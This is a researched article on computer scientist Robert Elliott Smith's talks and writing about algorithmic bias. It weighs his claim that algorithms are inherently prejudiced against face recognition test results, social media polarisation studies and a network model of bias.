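# Robert Elliott Smith's talks, interviews and articles on algorithmic bias since 2019

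## Smith, his book, and where he has spoken since 2019

Robert Elliott Smith is a computer scientist from Alabama who has long lived in London and has worked on artificial intelligence for more than thirty years. In 2019 Bloomsbury published his first book for general readers, *Rage Inside the Machine*, whose subtitle refers to how to keep the internet from "making bigots of us all". In the book, Smith argues that programs that sort people and predict their behaviour are inherently prejudiced, whatever their makers intend. He has since made this argument in podcasts, radio interviews, lectures and festival panels, most of them between summer 2019 and spring 2021.

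An algorithm is a fixed procedure that a computer follows, such as long division. Smith mostly uses the word more narrowly, for the statistical programs that rank posts, recommend purchases, match people on dating sites or classify them for advertisers. He uses the word "simplification" for the way these programs reduce a person to a small number of variables they can compute with. "Algorithmic bias", a broader term that did not originate with Smith, covers any systematic errors or unfair results that fall more heavily on some groups than on others. A researcher can measure algorithmic bias in a system without accepting Smith's explanation of it.

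### An engineer's career

Smith's field is evolutionary computation, a family of methods in which a program starts from random candidate solutions, scores them, recombines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats this for many generations. He specialises in genetic algorithms, which are one of these methods. In *Big Tech, data ethics and bias in the age of algorithms*, a biography for the Australian festival WOMADelaide, the organisers say he helped to create programs that work out manoeuvres for fighter jets, model the immune system, detect emotion in financial markets and offer an account of how political polarisation spreads through social networks. His clients have included the US Navy, Boeing, Airbus and BT.

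Smith grew up in Birmingham, Alabama, while the authorities were busing pupils between neighbourhoods to desegregate the schools, and he often mentions this in his talks about algorithms. In *Social Media & Partisanship* (2020), an episode of the American partisanship podcast The Purple Principle, he recalled describing his research to a blind date in 1987, when he was a PhD student working on AI. The date told him he was morally confused about it. At the time he would have argued that technology has no morals and only its users do. He now thinks that view is "slightly irresponsible" where AI is concerned, though he still considers AI useful and powerful.

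When the book came out, Smith was a part-time Senior Research Fellow in computer science at University College London (UCL), where he helped to found a centre for the study of decision-making under uncertainty. He was also chief technology officer of BOXARR, a company he co-founded, whose software helps industrial firms handle very complex projects. Interviewers sometimes call him a professor, but his present UCL title is Senior Honorary Fellow, according to *Dr Robert Smith*, his profile at the speakers' agency Speakers Associates.

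Although Smith criticises algorithms, he has spent most of his working life building them. Digital Catapult (2021), a British innovation centre for digital technology, announced in August 2021 that it had appointed him Head of Artificial Intelligence. He later became its director of technology for AI and data science. According to Digital Catapult's *Robert Smith*, he oversaw a programme for AI start-ups in that post, as well as a committee that advises organisations on AI ethics. He has since left. He is also a founding trustee of We and AI, a charity that tries to improve public understanding of AI in the UK and initially put particular emphasis on racial bias.

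### The book and its readers

Smith accepts that some programmers are prejudiced and that some data reflects an unjust past, which are the usual explanations for biased algorithms. He argues that correcting both would still leave a problem, because a program must simplify people before it can predict anything about them, and judging people by a simplified category is prejudice. Much of the book supports this argument with history. He starts with al-Khwarizmi, the mathematician whose Latinised name gave us the word "algorithm", and continues through the bell curve, Darwin, Adam Smith's economics, IQ tests, eugenics and Noam Chomsky's linguistics. He contends that modern software inherited old, unscientific assumptions about people through this history.

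Smith also makes a more hopeful argument, drawn from his own research on genetic algorithms. These algorithms search by recombining candidate solutions, so they stall when the candidates are nearly identical and keep finding new solutions when the candidates vary. Smith concludes that diversity makes societies robust too. This is an analogy, so a reader could accept the engineering result and still want separate evidence for the political claim.

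The best-known review of the book is an early one, Cory Doctorow's *Rage Inside the Machine* (2019), which appeared on the blog Boing Boing in the week the book was published in Britain. Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, called the book "a vital addition to the debate" and made its argument more political by connecting the simplifications of computer science with neoliberalism and the way it values people. He argues that the designers of prediction systems have concluded that the best way to scale them up is to make people more predictable, so people are penalized whenever they stray from the options the software can handle. This implies that people change to fit the software's description of them, a causal claim that needs separate evidence from the claim that the software misdescribes them.

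The other substantial review, Walid Magdy's two-page *Robert Elliott Smith* (2022), came from Smith's own discipline and appeared in the journal *Genetic Programming and Evolvable Machines*. Magdy had expected a technical book but found a mixture of history, philosophy, economics and memoir, about 80% of it easy for non-experts to follow. He agreed with Smith that words such as "intelligence" and "learning" cause trouble because they mean one thing for a person and another for a machine, and that it is dangerous to reduce intelligence to something measurable, as IQ tests do. Writing before ChatGPT's release, he also agreed that AI was far from replicating human intelligence.

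Both reviews are warm and raise no serious objections, but the praise is not entirely independent. Doctorow also endorsed the book on a page of Smith's website, *Praise for Rage Inside The Machine*, alongside David Goldberg, who wrote a well-known textbook on genetic algorithms. The one author who recommends the book in Book DNA's *Rage Inside the Machine* begins by admitting bias, because Smith is an old friend. The book did receive recognition from outside Smith's circle when the Business Book Awards shortlisted it in 2020. None of the reviewers set out to test its thesis.

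### Where he took the argument

Smith spoke to a range of audiences, not just sympathetic ones. One of his first talks was at Google, whose products he criticises, and Talks at Google's *Rage Inside The Machine* (2019) is a 56-minute video of it. That autumn he was a guest on Rising Up With Sonali (2019), a left-wing American programme, whose host introduced him in the context of fake news, online hate and the 2016 election. The following summer he talked to Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, for its podcast *Hardly Working*. According to the episode's summary, preserved in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Hardly Working with Brent Orrell*, Orrell asks whether computer programs can uphold inclusion, diversity and fairness.

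In The Small Business Advocate's *Why indifferent technology sometimes seems evil* (2019), Jim Blasingame, a fellow Alabamian who hosts a radio show for small firms, asked Smith why an algorithm that is indifferent to your existence might seem evil. Smith also went on *Coast to Coast AM*, an overnight American radio show that often covers conspiracy theories. He promised beforehand to tell its listeners that the social effects of algorithms are not a conspiracy but something far worse.

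The most pointed challenge in the publicity for these events came from the BBC World Service. In the notes to Trending's *Can an algorithm be racist?* (2019), the producers described Smith's view that algorithms are prejudiced by nature and asked whether the machines are to blame or only mirror who we are. Salon London (2019), which runs talks and book events, also raised with ticket buyers the possibility that big data simply reveals ugly truths about people and their institutions. This is the obvious rival to Smith's explanation. If a program accurately reports a pattern that society has produced, the fault lies largely with society, and a less simplified program might report the same pattern.

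Smith spoke at greater length on science podcasts. Instant Genius' *Robert Elliott Smith* (2019) is a 40-minute conversation for the BBC Science Focus podcast that covers the roots of algorithmic bias in eugenics. Immediate Media's *Bonus Episode* (2019), a Science Focus production with Smith, ran ten days later as a special edition of another podcast. The longest interview, at almost 85 minutes, is Physical Attraction's *Rage Inside The Machine* (2020). Its host thought the book was really about the danger of turning what matters in human life into numbers. Curiosityness (2021), a general-interest podcast, covered social media and whether AI can replicate human intelligence.

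In Australia, Smith discussed personal data and the power of large technology companies with the legal scholar Julia Powles and the writer Peter Lewis (WOMADelaide, *Big Tech, data ethics and bias in the age of algorithms*, 2020). He also gave a talk at the University of New South Wales, chaired by the law lecturer Katharine Kemp. UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Robert Elliott Smith* includes his line "I'm not just an algorithm and neither are you," which sums up the book well. Salon London (2020) invited him back during the pandemic for an online book club. Smith reports in *Investigating the Invisible (new podcast series)* that he appeared on the first episode of a We and AI podcast with the science writer Angela Saini, another of the book's endorsers.

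Smith announced several of the events below by day and month only. He lists *Coast to Coast AM* and the Byte the Book panel between the BBC broadcast of October 2019 and the Blasingame interview of November 2019, so both took place in 2019. He lists the Tortoise breakfast between that interview and the book club of May 2020. The university talk in Sydney is undated, but WOMADelaide supported it, so it was very probably part of the same trip.

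| Date | Outlet | Format | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2019 (video online) | Talks at Google | Lecture | Recording, blurb |
| 11 September 2019 | Salon London | Talk | Blurb |
| 27 September 2019 | Rising Up With Sonali | Broadcast interview | Blurb |
| 1 October 2019 | *Popoff with Mary Jane*, KAHI, California | Local radio interview | Smith's announcement |
| 4 October 2019 | BBC World Service, Trending | Radio interview, 23 minutes | Recording, blurb |
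| 9 October 2019 | BBC Science Focus, Instant Genius | Podcast, 40 minutes | Recording, blurb |
| 11 October 2019 (London time) | *Coast to Coast AM* | Overnight radio interview | Smith's announcement |
| 4 November 2019 | Byte the Book, London | Panel on AI and the creative industries | Smith's announcement |
| 12 November 2019 | The Small Business Advocate | Radio interview in three segments | Blurbs |
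| 7 January 2020 | Tortoise, London | Open discussion over breakfast | Smith's announcement |
| 2020 (audio online 9 June) | WOMADelaide | Festival panel | Recording, blurb |
| 2020, probably | UNSW Centre for Ideas, Sydney | Talk | Recording, blurb, one quotation |
| 3 May 2020 | Salon London | Online book club | Blurb |
| 30 July 2020 | American Enterprise Institute, *Hardly Working* | Podcast, 44 minutes | Blurb, in My Podcast Data's index |
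| 6 August 2020 | The Purple Principle | Podcast | Full transcript |
| 3 September 2020 | Physical Attraction | Podcast, 85 minutes | Recording, blurb |
| 30 March 2021 | Curiosityness | Podcast | Recording, blurb |
| Undated | We and AI, *Investigating the Invisible* | Podcast | Announcement by Smith |

Half of these eighteen appearances came out between August and November 2019, as is usual for an author promoting a new book. The Purple Principle's transcript is the best guide to how Smith argues when questioned. Its hosts also promised a second episode, about his Alabama childhood, but it has not been found.

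The blurbs are much weaker evidence of what he said, because their writers often borrowed from other texts. The notes for both Science Focus and Curiosityness repeat the phrase "bigotry, greed, segregation and mass coercion" from the book's sales copy, and the Sydney organisers described Smith in words taken from Doctorow's review. Such a blurb is good evidence that an event was planned and what its subject was, but it cannot show how Smith answered an objection there.

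The record of his opinion journalism is also incomplete. Smith lists The Guardian, USA Today and The Big Issue among the publications he has written for, but he gives no titles or dates for the Guardian and USA Today pieces, and neither has been found.

The dated appearances stop after March 2021. Smith started at Digital Catapult that August, and a full-time post may have left him less time for podcasts, though he has not said so. He may still have given talks, since those to companies and regulators rarely leave a public recording. Speakers Associates' *Dr Robert Smith* (2026), a biography for event organisers, lists an undated talk at the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, and a fee of under £10,000. The agency is taking bookings for 2027.

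The pitch is aimed at a new audience of boards and executives who have bought AI systems and may have to defend a decision about hiring, credit or prices. It has also softened a little. In 2019 Smith was telling audiences that the prejudice in these systems was there by nature. Speakers Associates still calls the bias structural, but it summarizes the book as saying that apparently neutral data and models "can encode prior injustice", which plenty of people who reject Smith's thesis would agree with.

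## Why he says algorithms are prejudiced, with face recognition as the case

When Smith tells an audience that algorithms are prejudiced by nature, he is relying on a short argument about simplification. He gave a clear version of it in 2020, after a host of The Purple Principle remarked that people usually think of algorithms as very complex, whereas his book treats them as too simple. Smith replied that AI is complex in its scale and speed, but "at its root, it's highly simplifying". His argument has four steps:

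1. A program that recommends a purchase on Amazon or a date on Tinder must first reduce each person to "a tractable number of variables".
2. Reducing people to a few variables means generalising about them, since the program treats everyone with the same values alike.
3. To generalise about people is to prejudge them.
4. Prejudging is what "prejudice" literally means, so the program is prejudiced.

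The third step is the weak one. Smith supports it by saying that "to prejudge means to simplify and generalize", but this only shows that people who prejudge must simplify. He needs to show the converse, that people who simplify must prejudge, and in a way that matters morally. A fairground that uses a height bar reduces each child to one number to decide in advance whether a ride is safe for them, and it will be wrong about some children. Hardly anyone would call the rule prejudiced, because height affects safety and a mistake does the child very little harm.

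The word "prejudice" also changes meaning during the argument. In the last step it means judging before all the facts are in, which doctors and insurers do every day. Most listeners will take it to mean unfair treatment of a group, which is worse. Smith does say that algorithms are prejudiced "in that sense", but the qualifier is easy to miss on the radio.

It is also not obvious that the variables are few. Smith calls their number "tractable" in one sentence and "small" in the next, but a tractable number no longer has to be small, since a modern neural network can compute with thousands of numbers about one person. Extra variables help a program tell individuals apart, but they can also give it indirect evidence of race or religion, as a postcode often does.

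### Automating a bias, or creating one

Smith accepts the more common view that programs copy the bias of their makers or their data, but he sees a further danger in "the inherent way that algorithms simplify and categorise people". He wrote this in February or early March 2019 on the blog where he later posted *A.I.: Airplanes and Interdependencies*. He was sharing a video of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, speaking at an event in honour of Martin Luther King. He wrote that he couldn't agree more with her statement that "if you don't fix the bias, then you are just automating the bias."

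To test his thesis, one should therefore look for any unfairness that remains after a company has corrected its data and its designers' assumptions. Even shocking examples of programs trained on unjust records are not evidence for or against it.

Smith is more cautious in his post on Donald Trump's AI initiative, from about the same time, than in the four-step argument. He writes that techniques for quantifying people have been valuable in social science when used carefully, but have "often drifted into supporting prejudice, intolerance, and hate". This is a historical claim, and easier to defend. On this view, prejudice is a constant risk of simplification, but care can reduce it.

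Smith did not always believe even this much. The blind date who called him morally confused in 1987 was a New Yorker he had taken to Burly Earl's, a bar in Birmingham, Alabama. AI was an obscure term then, so he had to explain his research, and a local man who had been listening said, "Heil Hitler, pal!" They left, and at the car she told him what she thought of his work and ended the evening. He never heard from her again.

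Smith says he filed the episode away until he wrote the book. When the interviewer asked what had changed his mind about AI, he pointed to recent elections and the influence of algorithmic feeds on them, rather than to the date about thirty years earlier.

### Bertillon, Will West and Lombroso

Smith applied his argument to faces in *Face recognition tech is everywhere but it has prejudices*, an opinion article for The Big Issue, the British magazine sold by homeless people. The article is undated, but it almost certainly dates from the summer of 2019 or soon after. Its introduction mentions calls for London's Metropolitan Police to drop face recognition. On 3 July 2019, the University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019) announced that its researchers had found significant flaws in the trials. The next day, Thompson (2019) reported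 in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the researchers had urged the force to stop. Smith also writes that Google's software pasted his wife's smile from one holiday photo into another "five years ago", and he had blogged about that incident in 2014.

The article starts with Alphonse Bertillon, who introduced a system of body measurements in 1882 to identify criminals. Smith then describes Will West, a black man who arrived at Leavenworth prison in Kansas in 1903, where another black prisoner had the same name and the same measurements. Smith thinks such errors were inevitable, because the measurements "reflected the racial biases of the era". He says that fingerprints quickly replaced Bertillon's system because of mistakes like this one.

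The last part of this famous story is probably wrong. Olsen (1987) went through the dates in *A Fingerprint Fable*. He worked for the Kansas Bureau of Investigation and was not an academic historian, but he could check the key dates against published copies of the prisoners' cards. He accepts that both men were at Leavenworth and had very similar measurements. However, the records clerk measured Will West in May 1903 and did not fingerprint either man until October 1905. In between, the clerk learned about fingerprinting from a Scotland Yard sergeant at the 1904 World's Fair in St Louis, and the clerk's father, the warden, got permission to adopt it. Olsen found no mention of the West case in print before 1918. The clerk's two articles on identification do not mention it either.

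According to the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *History of Friction Ridge Skin*, systematic fingerprinting in the United States began in 1902, the year before West arrived. Even so, the popular story that Smith tells also appears on that page and in Dickinson College's *Fingerprints*.

Even the part that holds up is poor evidence of racial bias, because one coincidence cannot show that a method makes more mistakes with one race than with another. Wertheim, in *Fact or Fiction*, a thread on a fingerprint examiners' forum, mentions later evidence of family links suggesting that the two men were twins separated at birth. A forum post is weak support, but if it is right, that would be a simpler explanation for their matching measurements.

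Smith also says that Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, developed fingerprinting in 1892 and inspired Bertillon's work. He gives no source for Galton's influence on Bertillon, and by his own dates Bertillon's system came ten years before Galton's fingerprinting.

His remaining example, the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso, is a much better example of prejudice. Lombroso claimed that measurements of a face revealed a person's criminal potential, which is a judgement of character, whereas Bertillon only wanted to know whether two records belonged to the same man. Smith likens today's algorithms to both systems, but when the police search for a face, they are trying to identify someone, as Bertillon did. The fair question about such a search is whether its mistakes affect some groups more than others.

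### What a machine keeps of a face

Smith says modern face recognition still relies on simplified measurements, now hidden under "a sea of mathematical and computational techniques". He is right that it simplifies. Grother, who tests these systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the procedure in a set of slides. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers called a template. The program then computes a similarity score for two templates and reports that they belong to the same person if the score is above a threshold chosen by the system's owner.

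The slides include two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 each produced a strong match. The newer algorithms still reduce Lennon's face to numbers, as the older ones did, but they do it better.

Smith objects that nobody can "query an algorithm as they could an eyewitness". He is right that an algorithm cannot explain itself under cross-examination, but a laboratory can test it on thousands of faces and count its mistakes, which would be impractical with an eyewitness.

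For NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested nearly 200 algorithms from almost 100 developers. They used more than 18 million images of over 8 million people, according to the agency's bulletin, *NIST Releases First of-its-Kind Report Detailing Demographic Differences in Face Recognition Algorithms*. Most of the algorithms performed differently for different groups, NIST said in the announcement carried by infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). ID Tech Wire reported that some were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

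Ratios like that can hide how small the underlying rates are. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for black women and 0.025% for black men, which implies 0.01% for white men. The association represents the industry and has an interest in making the rates look small, but the arithmetic is sound. Whether 0.1% is small in practice depends on how many comparisons the police make.

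NIST only partly supports Smith's account of the causes. For *FRTE Demographics*, its running record of these differences, the agency compares good portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, and compares the rate across groups. NIST says false matches occur mainly because faces are anatomically similar. Simplification can blur the small differences between such faces. But NIST also says that an algorithm's scores can be higher for one group because developers trained it on too few faces from that group. This is the more common explanation, and better data would help. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) found that the gaps remained in September 2026.

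### The British police tests

The most useful British figures come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database for a face after a crime. The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for their faces among about 180,000 custody photographs. It had balanced the photographs between Asian, black and white people and between men and women.

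When a volunteer's own picture was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's picture left out, so any match was wrong. The share of these searches that return a match is called the false positive identification rate. It is normally much higher than a false match rate, because each search makes 180,000 comparisons.

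The laboratory later used footage of the same volunteers for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Live face recognition checks the faces of people passing a camera against a watchlist. The volunteers had each walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times in the summer of 2022. The laboratory ran the footage through Corsight's software, with the same 180,000 photographs serving as the watchlist.

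| False positive identification rate | Cognitec, threshold 0.8 | Corsight, threshold 50 | Corsight, threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Black | 5.5% | 1.71% | 0.54% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 2.67% | 0.83% |
| All volunteers | 2.7% | 0.52% | 0.17% |

(The two products score similarity on different scales, so their thresholds are not comparable.)

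With Cognitec's software, the rate for black volunteers was more than 130 times the rate for white volunteers, and black women account for most of that gap. Nobody had told the software to sort people by race, which supports Smith's view that a program can treat groups differently without anyone intending it.

The laboratory considers the Corsight software equitable at threshold 55 because the differences are not statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts, from three people: an Asian man, a black man and a black woman. Three people are too few to show a gap or rule one out. At threshold 50 there were 21 false alerts and the differences were significant. Real watchlists are much smaller than 180,000, which lowers the false alert rate for everyone. For a watchlist of 1,800 photographs, the laboratory expects about one false alert per 57,000 passers-by at threshold 55.

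The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, over 100 times as many as in the test, so the same threshold would probably produce more false matches in real use. A false match can turn someone whose photograph is in the database into a suspect.

The volunteers happened to include a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but their similarity scores were as high as those for two photographs of the same person, and the laboratory excluded the pair from its false positive analysis. Under Bertillon's system, the prison mistook Will West for his double when it had only the double on file. If only one twin were on file, modern software would quite likely make the same mistake with the other.

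### Inevitable, or only possible?

The results of the Cognitec test depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.8 the software found 99.0% of the people who were in the database, with the very uneven errors shown in the table. At 0.85 it still found 97.4%, false positives fell to 0.2%, and the laboratory could no longer detect a significant difference between groups. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the groups now differed in how often the software found them, at 98% for Asian volunteers, 91% for white ones and 87% for black ones. The templates were the same at every threshold, so the amount of unfairness changed without any change in the amount of simplification.

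Simplifying people makes unequal treatment possible but not inevitable. Suppose a system compares 10,000 innocent people from each of two groups with one photograph of a wanted man. If its false match rate is 0.1% for the first group and 0.5% for the second, it wrongly flags 10 people from the first and 50 from the second. If engineers then retrain it until both rates are 0.1%, it flags 10 from each, even though it still reduces every face to a list of numbers.

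Smith could reply, correctly, that the machine has still misjudged 20 innocent people based on a few numbers, and that equal error rates are no comfort to them. But that is a complaint about accuracy, and it would apply equally to a tired police officer who misidentified people from a photograph. It does not show that algorithms are prejudiced in the sense that made his claim alarming.

The people who choose the threshold deserve more of the blame than his argument gives them. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces knew the national system was biased and successfully lobbied to use it anyway, because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Smith deserves some credit for having warned in The Big Issue that a justice system under pressure to be efficient might bias its algorithms towards convictions,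 though he expected this to happen unconsciously.

The deputy commissioner of the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told the office about the problem earlier. In response to the criticism, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. If that holds up in use, it will be a counterexample to the idea that the prejudice is built in.

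By November 2026, the police inspectorate still found the facial recognition algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story. Some investigators also did not know that a match is only a lead, not evidence, and better software will not fix that.

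Thresholds do not transfer between products. Essex Police said it would set its Corsight system at 0.6 or above to keep errors even, but Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports a complaint from the campaign group Big Brother Watch that this figure came from a test of another company's software. Live systems can still make very few mistakes. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports one false match in more than 500,000 faces scanned by rail police in London, though a single mistake cannot show whether errors differ between groups. The trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests.

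### Machines and language

Smith makes a similar case about words. In spring 2019 he blogged about a data scientist's program that could distinguish stories in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, from real but absurd news 90% of the time. He looked at which words it relied on and found that "Florida", "cops" and "arrested" were the best signs that a story was true, while "Kavanaugh" suggested satire, probably because the examples dated from Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the Supreme Court. The program used a few effective shortcuts without any understanding of jokes. This illustrates his thesis better than the Will West case does, because the program really was prejudging stories by crude features, and its high accuracy concealed this.

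He went further in his Purple Principle interview, saying that anyone who has pressed the translate button on Twitter or Facebook will have found that "those translations are terrible". He attributed this to speech being highly idiomatic. That criticism is now dated, because current language models translate everyday text between major languages fluently and usually recognise common idioms, though they are less reliable in languages with little written material to learn from. These models also turn words into numbers, so that was not what made the translations of 2020 bad. Smith also holds that meaning for a human being is quite different from anything a computer does with language, and a good translation does not show whether he is right.

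## How he says social media feeds divide people

Smith thinks social media companies simplify people to sell to them. Facebook and its competitors earn their money from advertisers, who want to reach particular kinds of people, so the companies' programs sort users into categories. In his 2020 interview with The Purple Principle, he described a feedback loop that starts with this sorting.

The system that groups users for advertisers also chooses which posts they see, so different groups see different news, much of it upsetting. Smith calls this "the worst kind of narrowcasting". Narrowcasting sends each narrow audience its own content, while broadcasting sends everyone the same thing.

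Users often read only a headline before pressing "like" or "share", which Smith calls "very binary operations". He thinks people who consume mostly simplified media simplify themselves, until they are "behaving like algorithms" and making the effects stronger. Once the divisions are visible, outsiders can exploit them, as he says the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica did. When the host asked how much of the problem came from the system and how much from bad actors, Smith said it was "really hard to say".

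Smith had described part of this loop about two years earlier, in a blog post about a BBC video on phone addiction. He dismissed the video's talk of dopamine as "neuro-bullshit" and objected to the idea that anyone can simply manipulate people like machines. He wrote that the trouble was a society in which "we are treated like automata, so we act like automata". The post is consistent with his 2020 version only if people have actually become simpler, and he offers no measurements of that.

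Better evidence supports the middle of the loop. In *Political Polarization*, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics lists an experiment that recorded what people looked at separately from what they engaged with. Ideology was about seven times as strongly associated with engagement as with attention. A feed that learns mainly from likes and shares will therefore treat its users as more partisan than their reading suggests, which is the sort of simplification Smith has in mind.

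Feeds have also rewarded anger. A researcher interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *Guilty as Charged* studied posts by American politicians and partisan news sources, and found that hostility to the other side was the biggest predictor of a post going viral. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to give comments, shares and emotional reactions more weight than plain likes, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Bernoff summarises in *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict*. Smith's favourite example, the like, was therefore the weakest of these signals, but he was right that the ranking favoured posts that provoked people.

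He is less consistent about narrowcasting. Later in the same interview he says that Facebook "really does broadcast hate speech" and that its users absorb "what is effectively broadcast content". Facebook could narrowcast some posts and broadcast others, but if a hateful post reaches everyone, the advertisers' categories did not spread it.

### Cheap crowds and costly experts

Smith also blames the economics of AI for the decline of trust in experts. From the late 1960s into the 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that followed rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. He says these largely failed because getting knowledge from experts is hard and very expensive. Today's neural networks instead learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of data. Ordinary users supply that data almost for nothing, and Smith says some even pay to have it harvested.

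He concludes that AI and populism suit each other, since both in effect encourage people to trust the common man over the expert. He argues that a society needs people to trust those who have had the time to learn something, and that a feed built from the crowd's behaviour shows the crowd its own opinions.

The history is roughly right, but the conclusion confuses a program's method with its goal. A program can learn statistically from experts as well as from crowds. Developers train medical software on scans that radiologists have labelled, and AI companies now pay lawyers, doctors and programmers to write and grade examples. Expertise drops out of a news feed because the company designed the feed to maximise engagement, and a feed made of hand-written rules with the same goal would have the same fault. Populism was also successful without statistical AI. George Wallace, the segregationist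 governor of Alabama during Smith's childhood, won five states in the 1968 presidential election.

### The walls between opinions

Smith's concern is that people with different views are kept apart, not that they disagree. By "diversity" he means different views that meet, and by "polarisation" different views with "impenetrable walls" between them. His example is American cable news, where MSNBC and Fox News offer entirely different opinions but "don't mix their audiences", so in his terms having both makes the country polarised rather than diverse.

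This distinction comes partly from his schooldays in Birmingham, when desegregation buses brought black children from the Airport Heights neighbourhood to his elementary school. Smith says he grew up in a very racist environment and was frightened of the black children. Other white children were also bullying him. One of the black pupils noticed that he walked around looking at his feet and told him, "If you don't hold your head up, you'll be beat down your whole life." He calls this one of the most influential things that ever happened to him.

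The story illustrates what contact can do, but the children met in person every day, at a school where adults had some control over how they behaved. Strangers arguing on social media have none of this. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one moved slightly to the left, but not by a statistically significant amount.

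The cable news example also weakens the case for the loop, because Fox and MSNBC built their separate audiences without personalised feeds. The Purple Principle podcast's *Polarization as Plague* reused Smith's clips alongside several older causes of division, including the two-party system and party primaries. The political scientist Keith Poole dated the separation of the parties in Congress to around the late 1990s, before Facebook existed. Dominik Stecula, who studies the media, said that politicians featured in about a third of news coverage around 1980, 56% by the mid-1990s and 67% in 2016. Most of that rise also came before social media, so feeds did not start the division, though they may have made it worse.

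### The network model

At the end of the 2020 interview, Smith said that "our studies have definitely shown" the benefits of opening up connections between people. He was probably referring to a mathematical model he had worked on at UCL, which he had mentioned on his blog in 2018 as unpublished work led by a student. The team posted a preprint that August, *When facts fail* (Sikder, Smith and colleagues, 2018), and *Scientific Reports* published the final version in March 2020.

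Sikder, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *A minimalistic model of bias, polarization and misinformation in social networks*, imagine a network of people trying to decide whether a statement such as "global warming is happening" is true. Each person starts with one piece of news, which is more likely to be right than wrong. In every round, everyone passes all the news they have received to their neighbours and believes whichever side has more pieces of news supporting it. They treat repeated news as fresh evidence, as people often do.

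Some of these people are biased. When a biased person receives news that contradicts their current belief, there is a fixed chance that they reject it, replace it with news that agrees with them, and pass that on. They can still change their minds if enough contrary news gets through.

The model has three main settings:

- *f*, the fraction of people who are biased
- *q*, the chance that a biased person rejects unwelcome news
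- *k*, the number of connections each person has

If no one is biased, everyone eventually agrees, and the shared view reflects the news they started with. If some people are biased, the long-run balance of news depends only on which sides those people end up on. When *q* is above one half, both biased camps and both kinds of news normally survive. When *q* is lower, one camp can convert the other, and the losing side's news may disappear.

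Where both kinds survive, even unbiased people end up divided, because some of them have mostly biased neighbours. The variance in the share of true news that different unbiased people hold is approximately

*f* *q*² *x*(1 − *x*) / *k*

where *x* is the average share. Suppose that 40% of people are biased, that they reject 60% of unwelcome news, and that 55% of the news in circulation supports the truth. With six connections each, the formula leaves about 26% of unbiased people believing the falsehood. With 12 connections this falls to 18%, and with 24 to 10%. Extra connections give people ways around their biased neighbours.

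This supports what Smith said about connections, though "definitely" is a strong word for a result that comes from a model rather than from real people. It gives much less support to his case against algorithms. The model uses the same rule to represent a user who ignores unwelcome news and a personalised feed that filters it out, so it cannot show which of them is to blame. In his post announcing the paper, Smith wrote that it shows polarisation to be "a natural dynamic" of social media, and added that algorithms can manipulate that dynamic. The first claim is a fair summary of the paper, but the second is not a result of the model, which doesn't include anything that manipulates the dynamic.

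Two of the findings complicate his argument. Social media also give people more connections, which reduces polarisation in the model, so the overall effect could go either way. Some bias is also useful. When few people are biased, and only mildly, chance events early on can eliminate one side's news, whereas stronger bias keeps both sides' news in circulation. The network is most accurate on average with an intermediate number of biased people.

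Sikder and colleagues also define polarisation somewhat differently from Smith. In their model it is the fraction of people who hold the minority view, so a town split evenly on a question scores the maximum even if its residents regularly discuss it on friendly terms, which Smith would call diversity.

The paper includes one test on real data, from a 2016 survey of opinion on global warming in American counties. The test used how often people discussed the subject with friends and family as a proxy for connections, and broadband coverage, adjusted for its effect on discussion, as a proxy for bias. As the model predicts, more people accepted that global warming was happening in counties with more discussion, and fewer did in counties with more broadband. The analysis accounted for 65% of the variation. But people use broadband for many things besides filtering the news, and Sikder and colleagues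 call the exercise "merely an initial exploration".

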